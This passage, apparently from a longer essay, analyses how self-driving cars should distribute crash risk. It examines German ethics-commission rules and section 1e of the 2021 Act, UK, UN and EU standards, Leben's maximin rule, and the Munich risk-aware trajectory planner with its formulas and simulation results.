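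Under the first part, cars may not favour the young over the old, although most Moral Machine players chose to favour the young. In TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, about a car that must hit either a child or an older person. The headline reads "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies".

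The second and third parts look contradictory, but the commission's explanation depends on timing. Engineers don't know who will be hurt when they write the software, so they may program cars to prefer damage to property over injury, injury over death, and fewer victims over more, provided that this reduces the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest. This is an *ex ante* argument, like Frick's. But the commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several in an actual emergency. It classed any killing or serious injury by an automated vehicle as a wrong.

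The commission could not agree about emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. Requiring the fewest deaths seemed reasonable to some extent, but the members reported that they had "not yet been able to bring" their discussions "to a satisfactory end" and asked for further studies. The report therefore left open the main question about numbers, which Taurek and Parfit had debated forty years earlier.

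Passengers raise a similar difficulty. In the commission's example, a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing and can avoid them only by driving off a cliff. The commission, like Millar in the tunnel case, was uneasy about letting a programmer decide that the driver should die. It held that nobody has to sacrifice their own life for others, but also that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice bystanders. If the children count as bystanders, the car can't satisfy both principles, and the commission didn't resolve the case.

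The commission tried to reassure manufacturers by comparing crash software to an airbag, which occasionally kills someone. The death is a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. The comparison fits a sensor failure better than a deliberate swerve. An airbag that kills has usually gone off at the wrong moment, while a car that hits a cyclist because its planner ranked that path highest has done what its designers intended.

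### What the 2021 law requires

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving took effect in July 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) calls it the first national framework for Level 4 vehicles. The Act lets these vehicles operate without a driver in areas that the authorities have approved, under a "technical supervisor" who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre from outside. The supervisor can't help in the blocked lane, because the car has to handle sudden dangers by itself.

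Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act lists what the car's equipment must be able to do. The wording comes from the government's bill, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), which became law "almost unchanged", according to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. The car needs an accident-avoidance system that

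1. aims to avoid and reduce damage;
2. takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it can't avoid harming one or another of them, with the protection of human life as the highest priority;
3. does not weight people further by personal characteristics when it can't avoid endangering one human life or another.

"Legal interests" are the things the law protects, such as life, bodily integrity and property. The government said it wanted a general framework for programming because no list of particular dilemmas could be complete.

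Section 1e leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, its permission to reduce the number of injuries and its special protection for uninvolved people. A court might still read a ban on offsetting into the Act, because the government wrote that anyone weighing legal interests should consider the commission's points and that any provision on dilemmas must conform to the constitution. But a carmaker who reads only the Act's text finds a duty to reduce damage and a high priority for life, and could reasonably conclude that the car should minimise deaths.

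The third requirement is also narrower than it looks, because its wording doesn't clearly forbid an "ethical knob" that gives the people in the car extra weight. The government's examples of personal characteristics are age, sex, and physical or mental constitution, and don't include being a passenger.

The manufacturer has to fill these gaps by deciding how a serious injury compares with a minor one, how small a risk of death must be before injuries can be weighed against it, and which probabilities to use. It then carries out a risk assessment and makes a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the car meets the requirements of section 1e. The authority grants the operating permit. The government expected that officials would at first be unable to test everything, so for a transitional period it accepted the manufacturer's declaration where they couldn't. Section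 1e does not require the manufacturer to publish its weights.

The detailed approval procedure is in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). Parliament last amended it in May 2026. Three months earlier, the industry association Bitkom had asked for simpler approvals and fewer duplicate checks in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), which also proposes changes to the part of the Road Traffic Act that contains section 1e.

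Approvals so far offer little evidence of how the authority would judge a table of harm scores. The best-known one, given to a Mercedes system in December 2021, covered Level 3 driving and was based on a UN regulation, not on the new Act. In November 2022 the authority approved a driverless parking system from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch for a garage at Stuttgart airport. That system is Level 4, but its cars move through the garage at walking pace, so they will rarely have to choose between harming a passenger and harming two cyclists.

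### The blocked lane under German rules

In the blocked-lane case, the commission's ban on offsetting most clearly rules out option B. Swerving would protect the passenger by exposing two cyclists to a risk of serious injury and death, which is the kind of trade the commission rejects. The cyclists may also count as uninvolved, since they were in no danger until the car turned towards them. But the commission didn't define the term, and someone could argue that anybody travelling on the road helps create its risks. A pedestrian on the pavement would more clearly be uninvolved.

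The remaining options are braking and the bus lane, and the choice between them depends on what "reducing the number of personal injuries" means. The table gives the expected number of people harmed under each of two readings of that phrase.

| Reading | A: brake | B: swerve | C: bus lane | Better of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who is hurt or killed | 0.04 | 0.41 | 15 | Brake |
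| Count deaths first, and injuries only to break ties | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | Bus lane |

The wording of rule 9 suggests the first reading. The report's explanation, where the commission ranks injury as preferable to death, and the priority for life in section 1e both suggest the second. Under the second reading, the scorers' disagreement about bruises does not matter, because no number of bruises can outweigh a risk to life.

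If "highest priority" means that any risk of death, however small, comes before any injury, then under the second reading cars would injure millions of bus passengers to prevent a single death, as they would under the *ex post* version of limited aggregation. German lawmakers can hardly have wanted that. But a manufacturer that ignores very small risks of death has to choose a cut-off, and neither the commission nor parliament provided one.

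Option C faces a further obstacle. According to the Library of Congress (2021) summary, the Act requires the car to be able to obey the traffic rules by itself, and to bring itself to a minimal risk state if it could continue only by breaking them. Ordinary cars generally may not use bus lanes in Germany. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the manufacturer to have the car brake, although the passenger's family could reply that the duty to protect life matters more than obeying a lane marking.

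None of this shows how to weigh serious injuries against minor ones. Both harm bodily integrity, a single legal interest, so the ranking in section 1e doesn't separate them. The commission mentions serious injuries when it condemns offsetting but gives no scale of severity. If a car had to either break one person's thigh or bruise two people, counting the injured would favour breaking the thigh, but all three scorers would choose the bruises, and surely the commission would too. A sensible engineer would weigh the injuries by severity, using the general duty to reduce damage as the legal basis.

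The scorers disagree again if the example is changed so that braking gives the passenger a 40% risk of serious injury and no risk of death. The car should brake by Scorer 1's scores (a total of 0.042 for braking against 0.045 for the bus lane) and by Scorer 2's (0.020 against 0.045), but it should take the bus lane by Scorer 3's (0.020 against 0.015). The ban on offsetting might settle this if it covers minor injuries to people who were previously safe. If it doesn't, a manufacturer could defend any of the three tables in its declaration to the authority.

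### Whether the ban and the permission are consistent

Closing the bus lane with a parked lorry brings out the tension in rule 9. In 100 such emergencies, braking would be expected to kill four passengers. Swerving would kill one cyclist and seriously injure forty. A car programmed to minimise deaths swerves, and a car that obeys the ban on offsetting brakes. (Scorer 1 would want it to brake in any case, because of the forty injuries.)

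The argument that the rules are consistent depends on the difference between choosing a rule and choosing a victim. Before anyone is in danger, a rule that reduces the number of victims can lower everyone's risk, including that of the people it eventually harms. It can then be justified to each of them, as the vaccination programme can. In the hijacking, the minister would have had to order the deaths of the particular people on the plane, who could see no benefit to themselves in the order.

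A critic can answer that the Aviation Security Act was also a rule made in advance. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane, and many frequent flyers also spend time in the stadiums and office towers the Act was meant to protect. If the victims' anonymity were enough to justify such a rule, the court should have seen some merit in the Act. Defenders of the commission can reply that a minister would still have made a fresh decision about known people, while a car only carries out its program. But the car's sensors pick out the two cyclists just as surely, and the cyclists have no more chance than the passengers did to escape a decision already made.

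The commission's condition creates another problem, because a rule that saves the larger group seldom reduces everyone's risk equally. Suppose cars whose brakes fail must hit either one pedestrian or a pair. Always sparing the pair, instead of leaving it to chance, cuts the average person's risk of death from a half to a third, as in Pan's example of two cars, but raises it from a half to certainty for someone who always walks alone. That person could reasonably deny that the rule was in their interest.

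Comparing the rule with human driving instead of with a coin toss could avoid this, but that test is too easy to pass. If self-driving cars have far fewer brake failures than human drivers have accidents, even the solitary walker is safer than before. But a very safe fleet that always sacrificed cyclists would also leave cyclists better off than human drivers do, and nobody would take this as a reason for sacrificing them.

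Kirchmair objects to the ban itself. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to take measures to protect life, and he argues that this gives the principle of minimising harm a prominent role, potentially even where it means offsetting lives. He thinks the 2021 Act falls short as a model for other countries because parliament was reluctant to regulate dilemmas comprehensively. The Constitutional Court answered a similar argument by saying that a duty to protect some people doesn't permit the state to kill others. It is less clear whether this reasoning applies to a car, because the car will harm somebody whatever its makers do, whereas the air force could have chosen not to act.

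The two parts of rule 9 fit together best if cars may reduce the number of victims among people who are already in danger but may not move serious danger onto people who are safe. This reading would allow a car with failing brakes to steer towards the smaller of two groups in its path. It would forbid the swerve towards the cyclists, even if four passengers died as a result and swerving might have killed only one cyclist. It also explains why the commission treated people "already imminently threatened" as a separate problem. But the commission could not agree on that problem, so this reading is a proposal for completing its rules, not a report of what it decided.

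### British, UN and European standards

Other authorities have mostly avoided ranking victims. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, contains no rule for choosing between a passenger and a cyclist. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer overall. The first aim is stricter than Germany's positive balance of risks but harder to check, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful drivers. In June 2025 the government planned to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027, with small pilots from spring 2026.

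A UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, an organised argument with evidence that the driverless system poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Countries will also share a method for validating the cars (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) received the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 28 July. Countries have six months from the official notice to object, so the regulation can't count as adopted before late January 2027. Even then, regulators will have to judge which risks are unreasonable.

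The European Union comes closer to the German approach. Its 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles also forbid weighting people by personal characteristics, and they forbid ranking the protection of people outside the car below that of people inside. The second rule would exclude any setting of an ethical knob that puts passengers first.

The European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a report by an expert group, goes further but is not binding. The group recommended that self-driving cars should not put any category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, at more risk than human drivers do, and that the cars should help correct the disadvantage of especially vulnerable road users. It treated dilemmas as part of ordinary driving, in which a car constantly distributes small risks among the people around it. An engineer following this approach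 would judge a car by how fairly it spreads risk over many journeys, and would have no separate rule for when the lane is blocked.

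## Two algorithms that look at how risk is spread

The European expert group asked engineers to spread risk fairly but gave them no formula. Derek Leben, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, had already proposed a rule that protects whoever faces the worst odds. Engineers in Munich later wrote a planner that gives the worst-off person some priority but also considers the total risk and how unequally it is spread.

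### Leben's rule

The algorithm in Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) needs only each person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre. The car finds the lowest chance under each manoeuvre and picks the manoeuvre where that chance is highest, a rule called maximin. Leben adds a tie-break in which the car sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If nothing separates the manoeuvres, the car chooses at random.

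The reasoning comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what rules people would accept for their society if they had to bargain in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hid who they were, so that nobody could favour their own class or talents. He argued that such people would be cautious and choose the arrangement best for the worst-off, because any of them might turn out to be among the worst-off. Leben takes this as an assumption and applies it to a crash, where the people bargaining don't know whether they will be in the car or in front of it. In a later book, *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues more generally that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures, and that Rawls's theory leads to maximin.

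A worked example in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) shows that the rule can choose the option with more expected deaths. Four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes and stays on course, each pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival and the passenger has a 99% chance. If it swerves into a wall, each pedestrian has a 99% chance and the passenger has a 1% chance. The lowest chance of survival is 5% if the car stays on course and 1% if it swerves, so the car stays on course. The expected number of deaths is then 3.81, compared with 1.03 for swerving.

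### When the three scorers agree

In the blocked lane, the lowest chance of survival anyone faces is 96% if the car brakes, 99.5% if it swerves and 100% if it enters the bus lane. Under Leben's rule, the car therefore enters the bus lane, and no harm scores are needed. But the rule compares only chances of survival, so it gives injuries no weight. If braking gave the passenger a 40% risk of a broken thigh and no risk of death, everyone would survive whether the car braked or entered the bus lane, and it would choose between the two at random.

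An obvious fix is to compare people's expected harm instead of their chances of survival. The table shows the largest expected harm that each option imposes on any one person.

| | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | Scorer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: brake in lane | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| B: swerve | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| C: bus lane | **0.0015** | **0.0015** | **0.0005** |

All three scorers now choose the bus lane, although they chose three different manoeuvres when they added up the harm. They would still agree if a minor injury scored anything up to 0.01, more than three times the official figure, whatever a serious injury scored.

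Maximin doesn't always produce agreement. Suppose a lorry blocks the bus lane and braking carries only a 2% risk of death for the passenger. Scorer 1 compares 0.020 for the passenger with 0.026 for each cyclist and brakes. Scorers 2 and 3 compare 0.020 with 0.015 and swerve. If they added up the harm instead, all three would brake, because swerving totals at least 0.030. The scorers agreed in the original case because a 50% chance of a bruise is so much milder than a 4% chance of death that no plausible scores could reverse the order. When the worst-off people under each option face similar harms, differences in the scores can change the decision.

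### Objections to maximin

If the bus lane held 3,000 standing passengers instead of 30, entering it would cause about 1,500 minor injuries. Using Scorer 1's or Scorer 2's scores, those injuries together are as bad as 4.5 deaths, more than a hundred times the total for braking. Maximin still picks the bus lane because no passenger's expected harm has changed.

People who accept limited aggregation may be happy with that answer, since they already think bruises shouldn't count against a serious risk to someone's life. The four pedestrians are a harder case for maximin. They face almost the same harm as the passenger, so even limited aggregation would count all of them, and saving them would lower the worst-off person's chance of survival by only four percentage points. Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects Leben's proposal and cites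 Norcross's argument about headaches. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports the criticism that maximin gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off.

It is also doubtful that people in the original position would choose the rule. Suppose they know that the crash involves five people and that each of them is equally likely to be any of the five. Their chance of survival is then about 24% if the car stays on course and 79% if it swerves. A self-interested person would surely want it to swerve, as would Harsanyi's observer. The veil leads to maximin only if it hides the odds of being each person. But Leben's rule uses the odds of surviving each manoeuvre, and it is hard to see why the people bargaining should know those odds but not the number of pedestrians. Rawls wrote in 1974 that he didn't mean maximin for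 small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that the result seems less strange to anyone who takes the veil seriously, and that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. The second point is true, but a utilitarian could say the same, so it gives no reason to prefer maximin.

The rule is also very sensitive to the estimates. If the passenger had a 6% chance of surviving the wall instead of 1%, the car would swerve and probably save all four pedestrians. A car probably can't tell 1% from 6% just before a crash. An error of that size wouldn't change the choice of a planner that adds up harm in this case, and it rarely would in others.

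Leben considers two other problems with the rule. One is that it counts only survival, although a young person who dies loses more years than an old one. He accepts that the car could use quality-adjusted life years, but it would then need health data about everyone nearby, and German and EU rules forbid weighting people by personal characteristics. The other is that the rule might reward carelessness, because it gives the most protection to the person most likely to die. The car would be less likely to swerve into a cyclist without a helmet than into one with a helmet. Leben answers that such dilemmas are rare and that a helmet helps in every other crash. This answer is convincing if cars use the rule only in emergencies, but less so if it also governs ordinary driving.

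### How the Munich planner estimates risk

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that works in all traffic, not only in dilemmas. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2023. Geisslinger's thesis, which had Leben as one of its examiners, explains the calculations in more detail.

The planner generates many possible paths for the next two seconds by varying the car's speed and its position across the road. A neural network predicts where other road users will be, using a map and up to two seconds of their past movements. For each tenth of a second, it produces each road user's most likely position with a two-dimensional bell curve around it. The probability of a collision is roughly the share of that curve within the space the car would occupy.

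To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how suddenly the collision would change each party's speed. For a road user with mass *m* and speed *v*, hit by another with mass *M* and speed *V* at an angle α, the change is

Δv = M / (m + M) × √(v² + V² − 2vV cos α)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by almost 48 km/h and the car's by a little over 2 km/h. The planner then converts this change into a harm estimate between 0 and 1:

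H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. In the records, a hit on the driver's side looked worse than one on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is occupied more often, so the team set the two sides equal. The model ignores age and gender. It also doesn't distinguish cyclists who wear helmets from those who don't, so it doesn't create the incentive that Leben worried about.

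The risk to person *i* from path *u* is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. A cyclist's chances of being hit at successive moments aren't independent, so the planner uses the highest value over the two seconds instead of a sum:

Rᵢ(u) = max over *t* of pᵢ(u, t) × Hᵢ(u, t)

Geisslinger and colleagues say they avoid judging whether death or a lifelong disabling injury is worse. But their *H* is the probability that the person suffers at least a serious injury, MAIS level 3 or above. Multiplying by *H* has the same effect as scoring every injury from a broken thigh to death as 1 and every lesser injury as 0. This is a fourth table of harm scores, more extreme than any of the three scorers would accept. The main advantage of *H* is that engineers can estimate it from crash records and calculate it quickly for thousands of possible collisions.

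### A limit on risk and four cost terms

The planner first removes any path whose risk is above a maximum acceptable level. If passing a cyclist would exceed that limit and the car could safely stay behind, it has to stay behind, however long the delay. The planner then scores the remaining paths by adding separate penalties for risk, discomfort and slow progress towards the destination, so it can still accept a little more risk to save time. If every path exceeds the limit, it compares them by risk alone.

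That cost has four parts. With *n* road users, the formulas are:

- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n. This is the utilitarian total divided by the number of people. (*B* stands for the "Bayes principle", the researchers' name for minimising overall risk.)
- **Equality:** J_E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over every pair of people, divided by the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.
- **Worst-off:** J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1. This uses harm alone and ignores how likely the collision is.
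- **Responsibility:** J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, where each *r* is at least 0 and less than 1, and is higher for people who are more responsible for the danger.

The thesis combines them as

J_Risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

where the *w*s are weights. Geisslinger gives three imaginary choices to show why he doesn't rely on a single principle. Each entry in the table shows a person's probability of a collision and the harm it would do.

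| Case | Option 1 | Option 2 | Who picks option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal risk | 50% of harm 1.0; no risk | 50% of harm 0.6 for each person | Total risk |
| Equal disaster | 100% of harm 1.0 for each person | 10% of harm 0.1; no risk | Equality |
| Certain injury | 100% of harm 0.6; 100% of harm 0.5 | 50% of harm 1.0 for each person | Worst-off |

The other two principles favor option 2 in every case, and Geisslinger expects many people to prefer it too. Used by itself, the equality term gives a strange result in the middle case, where it favors killing two people over exposing one of them to a slight risk.

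The worst-off term in the Munich formula is stricter than Leben's rule, although both are called maximin. Leben compares people's chances of survival, so a tiny risk of death barely counts against a manoeuvre. The Munich term penalises a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal collision as much as a certain one. Raising *H* to the power γ makes the term smaller, but the term still ignores how likely the collision is.

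The responsibility term reduces the weight of a person's risk if they helped to cause it. For each road user, the planner works out the area they could reach by moving legally. If a collision would happen outside that area, the road user is responsible for it, as when a cyclist would have to run a red light to get there. The planner also assigns some responsibility to drivers just for bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road, and to a vehicle that runs into another from behind. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the term will discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of cars they know will stop.

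The early version of this term in the 2022 preprint has a serious flaw, because it subtracts w_B J_R without dividing it by *n*. If five people are present and one has a responsibility of 0.5, that person's risk adds 0.2w_B to the cost through the first term and removes 0.5w_B through the last. Unless the other terms offset this, endangering that person would lower the total cost. The thesis warns of this danger and divides the term by *n*, which leaves the person's risk with a positive weight of 0.1w_B.

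### The blocked lane with the Munich formulas

The next table applies the formulas to the blocked lane, using Scorer 1's scores and counting all 33 people separately. It assumes that nobody is responsible and that γ is 1. *H* is the score of the worst injury each option could cause.

| | A: brake | B: swerve | C: bus lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, J_B | **0.00121** | 0.00158 | 0.00136 |
| Equality, J_E | 0.00242 | 0.00305 | **0.00026** |
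| Worst-off, J_M | 1 | 1 | **0.003** |
| Sum with equal weights | 1.0036 | 1.0046 | **0.0046** |

The total-risk term favours braking, as Scorer 1 did, but the other two terms favour the bus lane. With equal weights, the worst-off term determines the choice almost by itself. If engineers removed it, the car would brake only if total risk had more than 14 times the weight of equality. With 3,000 bus passengers and equal weights, the total-risk and equality terms together would favour braking, but adding the worst-off term would make the car choose the bus lane.

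Dividing by *n* also means that a crowd of safe bystanders could, oddly, change which path the car takes. Adding people who face no danger from any option shrinks the total-risk term but leaves the worst-off term unchanged.

The planner as built wouldn't produce these figures. It can't detect how many people are on a bus, so it would treat the bus as one road user. It also counts only harm from collisions, and the thirty passengers in the example fall because the bus brakes hard, so it would assign no risk to option C. An engineer who wanted the car to avoid causing such falls would have to add them to the model.

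### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some written to be dangerous. The scenarios covered city streets, country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. They compared their "ethical" planner, with equal weights, against a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car.

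| Who bears the harm | 100 highest risks, ethical compared with selfish | Harm in simulated crashes, ethical compared with selfish |
|---|---|---|
| The self-driving car | Similar, slightly higher | Broadly confirms the risk result |
| All other road users | Significantly lower | Smaller difference than in the risks |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users | Lower still | Similar |

Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks for everyone than the standard planner. The ethical planner also moved some risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and the risk to those road users fell by more than the car's risk rose. They still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because the same collision hurts them more.

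The results for risk are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers measured risk with the same model the planner used to minimise it. A planner that considers everyone's risk should do well on that measure almost by design. Simulated crashes are a more independent test, and in those the advantage for vulnerable road users mostly disappeared. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the simulations haven't yet shown that the planner injures fewer cyclists than a selfish one.

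### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose final values for the weights or for the maximum acceptable risk. They used equal weights only as an example in their simulations. They think the values should come from a social consensus among all road users, and that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different ones. The safety of human drivers gives a first indication of the maximum acceptable risk, though they expect the public to demand that machines be considerably safer.

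To find the weights, Geisslinger designed an online survey called the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. He borrowed the idea of the veil of ignorance and asked people to judge invented situations in which they had no personal stake. Each participant answers nine questions with two options each, and every answer limits the weights that person could hold. Suppose someone chooses the second option in the "unequal risk" case above, where two people share the risk. With γ at 1, the formulas imply

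0.3w_B + 0.6w_M < 0.25w_B + 0.5w_E + w_M, so w_B < 10w_E + 8w_M

One answer therefore rules out only people who care overwhelmingly about the total, and further questions have to narrow the range.

This survey is a better way to learn about risk than the Moral Machine's choices between certain deaths, because its questions match the terms in the planner. But Geisslinger aimed for only about 200 participants, and anyone could take part, so the answers can't represent a consensus of all road users. Someone also has to combine the participants' weights, and averaging them would hide disagreement, as it does in Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system. Letting each owner choose their own weights would avoid averaging but have the same problems as the ethical knob.

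Lando Kirchmair, who criticised Germany's law for regulating too little, and the philosopher Norbert Paulo published a critique of the planner in 2023. According to *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), Kirchmair and Paulo found it unclear why the researchers had chosen these principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how the results fit the law and public expectations. The planner does resolve conflicts precisely, by adding the weighted terms. But it lacks a justification for any particular weights, so the criticism about transparency applies more to the choice of weights than to the formula.

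### Risk from other road users' point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that planners usually estimate risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. Suppose the car passes another vehicle through its blind spot and pulls in front. The car may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has tracked the other vehicle throughout, but the other driver doesn't know the car is coming.

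They also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. That seems too harsh, because the planner's harm model assigns a pedestrian a much larger change of speed than the car and treats unprotected people separately. They are right that the planner estimates the probability of a crash using only the car's own predictions.

Their planner can minimise the car's own risk ("egoistic"), the risk from other road users' points of view ("altruistic"), or the average of the two ("collective"). It balances that risk against keeping to the planned route and speed. The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest on merging lanes and a US highway. They ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the others. In those three runs, other road users were slightly, moderately or very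 unsure of what the car would do.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The collective planner is close to the utilitarian rule, since it gives the car's risk and other people's risk equal weight. The altruistic planner did worst overall, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. These results suggest that ignoring the passenger is a poor way to reduce total risk.

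Considering other people's views didn't always slow the car down. On the merging lanes, when other drivers could easily predict the collective car's path, it took a narrow gap and travelled 94.2 metres on average, slightly farther than the egoistic car's 92.6. When other drivers were very unsure of its path, it dropped back and travelled 91.6 metres. At T-junctions, the egoistic car travelled farthest.

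The researchers had to choose the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because there are no good models yet of what other people expect a self-driving car to do. On a real road, a surprised driver might brake or swerve, which is a good reason to avoid surprising people, but the other vehicles in these simulations never reacted. Part of the reduction is in the car's prediction of how others would estimate the risk, which may not mean fewer crashes.

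### Checking a path against people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues judge paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people they affect, which include delay and obedience to the law as well as safety. Their test case comes from a video of a Tesla that stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road with a no-overtaking line, until a human driver took over and passed. A policymaker wants the car to obey the lane markings, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car following for long. The method scores a path from 0 to 1 for each of them at every moment, averages each score over the journey, and combines the results:

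S(path) = B(w) × (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃)

Here S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the three people's scores and the *w*s are their weights, which add up to 1. *B* is a "balance" factor that is highest when the weights are equal and falls to zero if any weight is zero.

The simulation had no oncoming traffic and compared four paths. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured overtaking with a wide gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights sometimes abruptly changed which path scored highest.

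The close pass wins even though the cyclist's safety counts for a third of the score, partly because of how the formulas work. Passing one metre closer than the cyclist prefers lowers the safety part of the cyclist's score by only 18%, and averaging over time makes a brief close pass count for little. The Munich planner avoids the averaging problem by using the highest risk at any moment. The scores also include no probability of a crash and no estimate of injury, so the result is of little use for deciding how a car should pass cyclists. The balance factor doesn't protect the cyclist either. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same amount and can't change which path wins unless it makes every score zero.

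Suryana and colleagues don't endorse illegal overtaking, and they present their method as a way to examine decisions, not to make them. They suggest that a regulator could work backwards from the path a car chose to the weights that would explain it, without seeing the company's code. The regulator would usually find a range of weights, since many weights lead to the same path, but could narrow the range by testing the car in many situations.

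Such a test would be useful because companies rarely disclose how their planners weigh one person's risk against another's. No company is publicly known to use Leben's rule or the Munich planner on the road. The Technical University of Munich said in 2023 that it had so far validated its planner only in simulations and would next test it in street traffic with its research car, EDGAR (TUM, 2023). The university has released the code, so any developer can try the formulas, but they would have to choose the weights.
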